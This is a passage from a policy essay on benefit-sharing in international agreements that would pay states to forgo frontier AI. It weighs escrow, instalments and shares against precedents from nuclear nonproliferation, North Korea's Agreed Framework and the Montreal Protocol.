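| Scholefield and colleagues | No sharing clause in the recommended provisions | None | None | A pause for unsafe models |
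| Belfield | Access to advanced chips | None, since the benefit is not cash | Chip exporters, who supply the access | Loss of chip imports |
| Scher and colleagues | Security and access to AI infrastructure | None among the inducements in the main text | The United States and China, for the regular budget | Loss of access to chips, then sanctions or stronger action |

The drafters specify what members must not build far more precisely than what they would receive. This is partly because nobody knows how large AI profits will be, but the drafters could still have fixed a percentage. Without a sum or a named payer, a cautious government should assume that *q*, the share it will actually receive, is low.

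### Sharing as a strategy

A frontier state might share AI's benefits out of self-interest. Cullen O'Keefe has proposed a coalition called Chips for Peace, whose members would adopt common safety rules and receive benefits that offset the burden of regulation. A frontier state could also use payments to protect its lead, by persuading allies to help it secure chips and rivals to stop trying to catch up. It would then have more time for safety tests.

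A state that pays others to forgo frontier AI could also offer them more than money. It could let foreign users run its models on servers it monitors, without giving them a copy. It could also share defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, promise military protection, or give other governments a seat on the bodies that decide how to test new systems. The Marshall Plan is an encouraging precedent, since the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion after the Second World War and gained allies and customers. But the United States did not ask those countries to give up a technology they thought they needed for their defence.

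A country that forgoes frontier AI may want power as well as benefits. Cheap access to a chatbot would barely change the balance of power between payer and recipient. A copy of the most capable model, or a veto over its use, would change that balance and might be enough to replace a national programme, but the payer would be giving up far more than if it handed over cash.

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, doubt that strategic sharing would help poorer countries much. They argue that it can keep those countries dependent, especially if the United States shares AI to strengthen its own dominance. Countries would have to choose an American or Chinese supplier. Many already choose between sources of aid in this way, but they would have fewer alternatives with AI because other rich countries have less of it to offer. Wiaterek and Snoeij also point to global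 health, where poorer countries have supplied genetic material for research but usually haven't received the resulting products in exchange.

They want recipients to bargain together, and they suggest that a country such as India could lead because AI companies want its customers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* describes Leicht's contrary view that the desire for AI sovereignty is misguided and leaves middle powers on a "permanent periphery". Both views could be right about different countries, since India can threaten to close a large market and Chad can't.

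The dependence that worries Wiaterek and Snoeij also makes a bargain enforceable. A payer can easily cut off access to a model on its own servers, so the recipient has a strong reason to comply. But the payer can also do so during an unrelated trade dispute. Giving the recipient chips and training would make it less vulnerable, but also better able to build frontier AI after taking the benefits.

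### What the nuclear treaty delivered

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons included a promise to share a future windfall. In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and release natural gas. Under Article V, members without nuclear weapons would share any benefits, paying as little as possible for the explosive devices and nothing for the research behind them.

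No member ever received such an explosion. The technique was expensive and left radioactive contamination. The United States ended its programme in 1977, and the Soviet Union set off its last peaceful explosion in 1988. The promise turned out to be worthless even though nobody broke it. A promise to share AI profits could also turn out to be worthless if competition keeps those profits low.

Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did receive help with civil uses of nuclear technology, partly through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency's Technical Cooperation Fund has recently sought a little under €100 million a year in voluntary contributions for projects such as cancer treatment and crop research. Divided among about 150 countries and territories, that is well under €1 million each. No government would give up a weapons programme for that sum, and the agency does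 not require recipients to. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty, still receives help. In 2007 the agency's board suspended or restricted 22 of Iran's 55 projects, but Iran continued to enrich uranium.

Some studies suggest that civil nuclear assistance can encourage weapons programmes. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, and reported in 2009 that countries which received assistance were more likely to start a weapons programme, especially if they faced military threats. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar pattern in 2014 for International Atomic Energy Agency projects on producing and handling nuclear fuel. The assistance may not have been the cause, because governments that already wanted weapons had more reason to seek assistance.

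Nicholas Miller's 2017 study was more reassuring. It found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. Miller argued that a power programme gives a country skills it could use to build weapons, but also attracts scrutiny and gives the country more to lose from sanctions. The same may be true of AI. A government whose hospitals depend on a foreign model has a reason to keep its promises, though a national training centre gives it more of the skills it would need to break them.

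### Reactors and oil for North Korea

In October 1994 the United States negotiated a more direct exchange with North Korea. Under the Agreed Framework, North Korea would freeze its plutonium reactors at Yongbyon and later dismantle them. In return, it would receive two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready. A consortium led by the United States, South Korea and Japan estimated that the reactors would cost about $4.6 billion, and South Korea agreed to pay most of it.

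The freeze at Yongbyon lasted eight years, and North Korea never finished two larger reactors it had been building. But Congress was reluctant to fund the oil, which often arrived late, and the consortium did not pour the first concrete for the new reactors until August 2002. Meanwhile, North Korea had been secretly acquiring technology to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb.

American officials confronted North Korea about the uranium in October 2002, and the consortium then stopped sending oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced it was leaving the nuclear treaty, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. By then, the partners had spent about $1.5 billion on the unfinished reactors, and the United States had contributed about $400 million to the consortium, mostly for oil.

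Eight years without new plutonium was a substantial gain for that amount of money. Inspectors could see that Yongbyon was idle, and North Korea benefited from the oil immediately. But each side would get most of what it wanted only at the end of the deal. North Korea would not dismantle its old reactors until the new ones were ready, so when the deal collapsed, the North had no new electricity and still had enough plutonium in its used fuel for several bombs.

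### Paying countries to give up CFCs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a more successful example. China and India did not join at first. They expected to need many more refrigerators and objected to paying for a problem that rich countries had caused. In 1990 the treaty's members created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992.

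Rich countries have since contributed about $5 billion. Developing countries ended nearly all their production and use of CFCs, the best-known of these chemicals, by 2010. The fund helped, but so did the treaty's restrictions on trade with non-members and the ten extra years it gave developing countries to comply.

The fund could calculate what it owed because factory owners could show what new equipment cost. Recipients also share control over the fund's spending, because developing and developed countries each have seven seats on its executive committee and a disputed decision needs a majority of both groups. This partly answers Wiaterek and Snoeij's objection, though the donors still decide how much to contribute.

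The extra cost of forgoing frontier AI is much harder to calculate. Countries lost little by switching refrigerator coolants, because the refrigerators still kept food cold. A state that gives up a frontier programme loses possible income and military power that nobody can measure in advance, and it has a strong incentive to exaggerate the loss.

A similar fund could still cover costs that countries can document, such as inspections, subscriptions to foreign models and moving chips into monitored buildings. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so even some universities would have to move their chips. Paying for the move would make joining easier for countries with little to lose, but it would not compensate the middle power in the table for forgoing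 a programme it valued at $100 billion.

### How either side could break the bargain

Even a generous offer will fail if the recipient doesn't expect to receive the money. If the middle power accepts $7.4 billion a year for 20 years, the remaining payments are still worth about $82 billion after five years. If the payer's AI is by then so far ahead that the recipient can't catch up, the payer can stop paying at little risk. A recipient that expects this will ask for more at the start or keep its own programme alive.

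Finke assumes that great powers would comply with an AI agreement mainly to protect their reputations. He adds that reputation is especially valuable if countries with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, which is uncertain. A payer that could automate most of its economy might not care whether the recipient would trust it again.

In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory. In return it received fuel for its power stations and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea twenty years later. Ukraine could count on the fuel once it was delivered, but the assurances still depended on Russia's intentions long after the warheads had gone.

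The recipient could also take the money and build frontier AI in secret. If inspectors have a 25% chance each year of finding a hidden programme, the government can expect to collect four years of payments before it is caught. At $7.4 billion a year, that would be nearly $30 billion, or about a seventh of the programme's $200 billion cost. Restricting the money to hospitals would not prevent it from helping to fund the programme, because the government could spend less of its own revenue on hospitals and put the difference into AI.

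Even under the ozone treaty, paying a country to end production did not fully prevent it. In 1999 the Multilateral Fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one type of CFC were rising again, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China. The producers appear to have been private companies breaking Chinese law, and emissions fell after the government acted. Air sensors had detected the CFC, but they could not detect a secret training run. A large data centre is still hard to hide, though, because it uses so much electricity.

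An AI agreement might also let a state leave legally. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows withdrawal after three months' notice, although the United Nations still does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate. Finke recommends four months' notice for AI because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took that long. Payments would therefore need to stop quickly once a country gave notice, or they could help fund its new data centre.

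### Escrow, instalments and shares

In an escrow arrangement, the payer deposits money with a third party, which releases it once the recipient has kept its promise. The United States and Iran used one to end the hostage crisis in January 1981. The United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. No one could release the money until Algeria confirmed that the hostages had left Iran.

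The hostages' departure was a single event that everyone could observe, but a state would have to keep forgoing frontier AI indefinitely. The third party would therefore have to decide repeatedly whether a suspicious inspection report proved cheating. The payer might also have influence over the third party. In 2023 the United States allowed Iran to transfer $6 billion from South Korea to Qatar for humanitarian purchases, but weeks later American and Qatari officials reportedly agreed to withhold the money. Escrow also requires money at the start, which a share of future profits can't supply.

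With instalments, neither side has to trust the other with the whole sum. China received annual payments for closing its CFC factories, each conditional on verified cuts in production. Under an AI agreement, the payer could send money every four months, to match the notice period Finke recommends, and the middle power would receive about $2.5 billion each time. A suspicious recipient could also switch off its training centre first and dismantle it later. But North Korea's experience is a warning against leaving most of the value until the end. Instalments also can't protect the recipient if the payer gains a decisive lead between payments.

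A state paid in shares of frontier developers would own part of the windfall before it arrived, and its payment would not depend on a yearly vote in Congress. At OpenAI's November valuation, the middle power's $100 billion would buy 8% of the company. Offering the same to twenty middle powers would take $2 trillion of shares, which is more than either OpenAI or Anthropic is worth. A government would have to buy those shares from their present owners or seize them.

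A state that owned the shares outright would keep them even if it cheated, so a trustee would have to hand them over gradually. The American government could still freeze shares in American companies. Governments that held shares would also profit if the developers moved faster, so they might oppose the limits the agreement was meant to support.

These arrangements all give the recipient a claim to money, but no way to enforce it once the payer no longer needs the recipient's cooperation. Finke describes proposals that could provide a means of enforcement, under which signatories would hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure and could halt development by withholding them. A recipient could then shut down the payer's chips if the payments stopped. This would make the promise of payment far more credible, but a frontier state would have to be willing to give other governments a veto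 over its most valuable industry.
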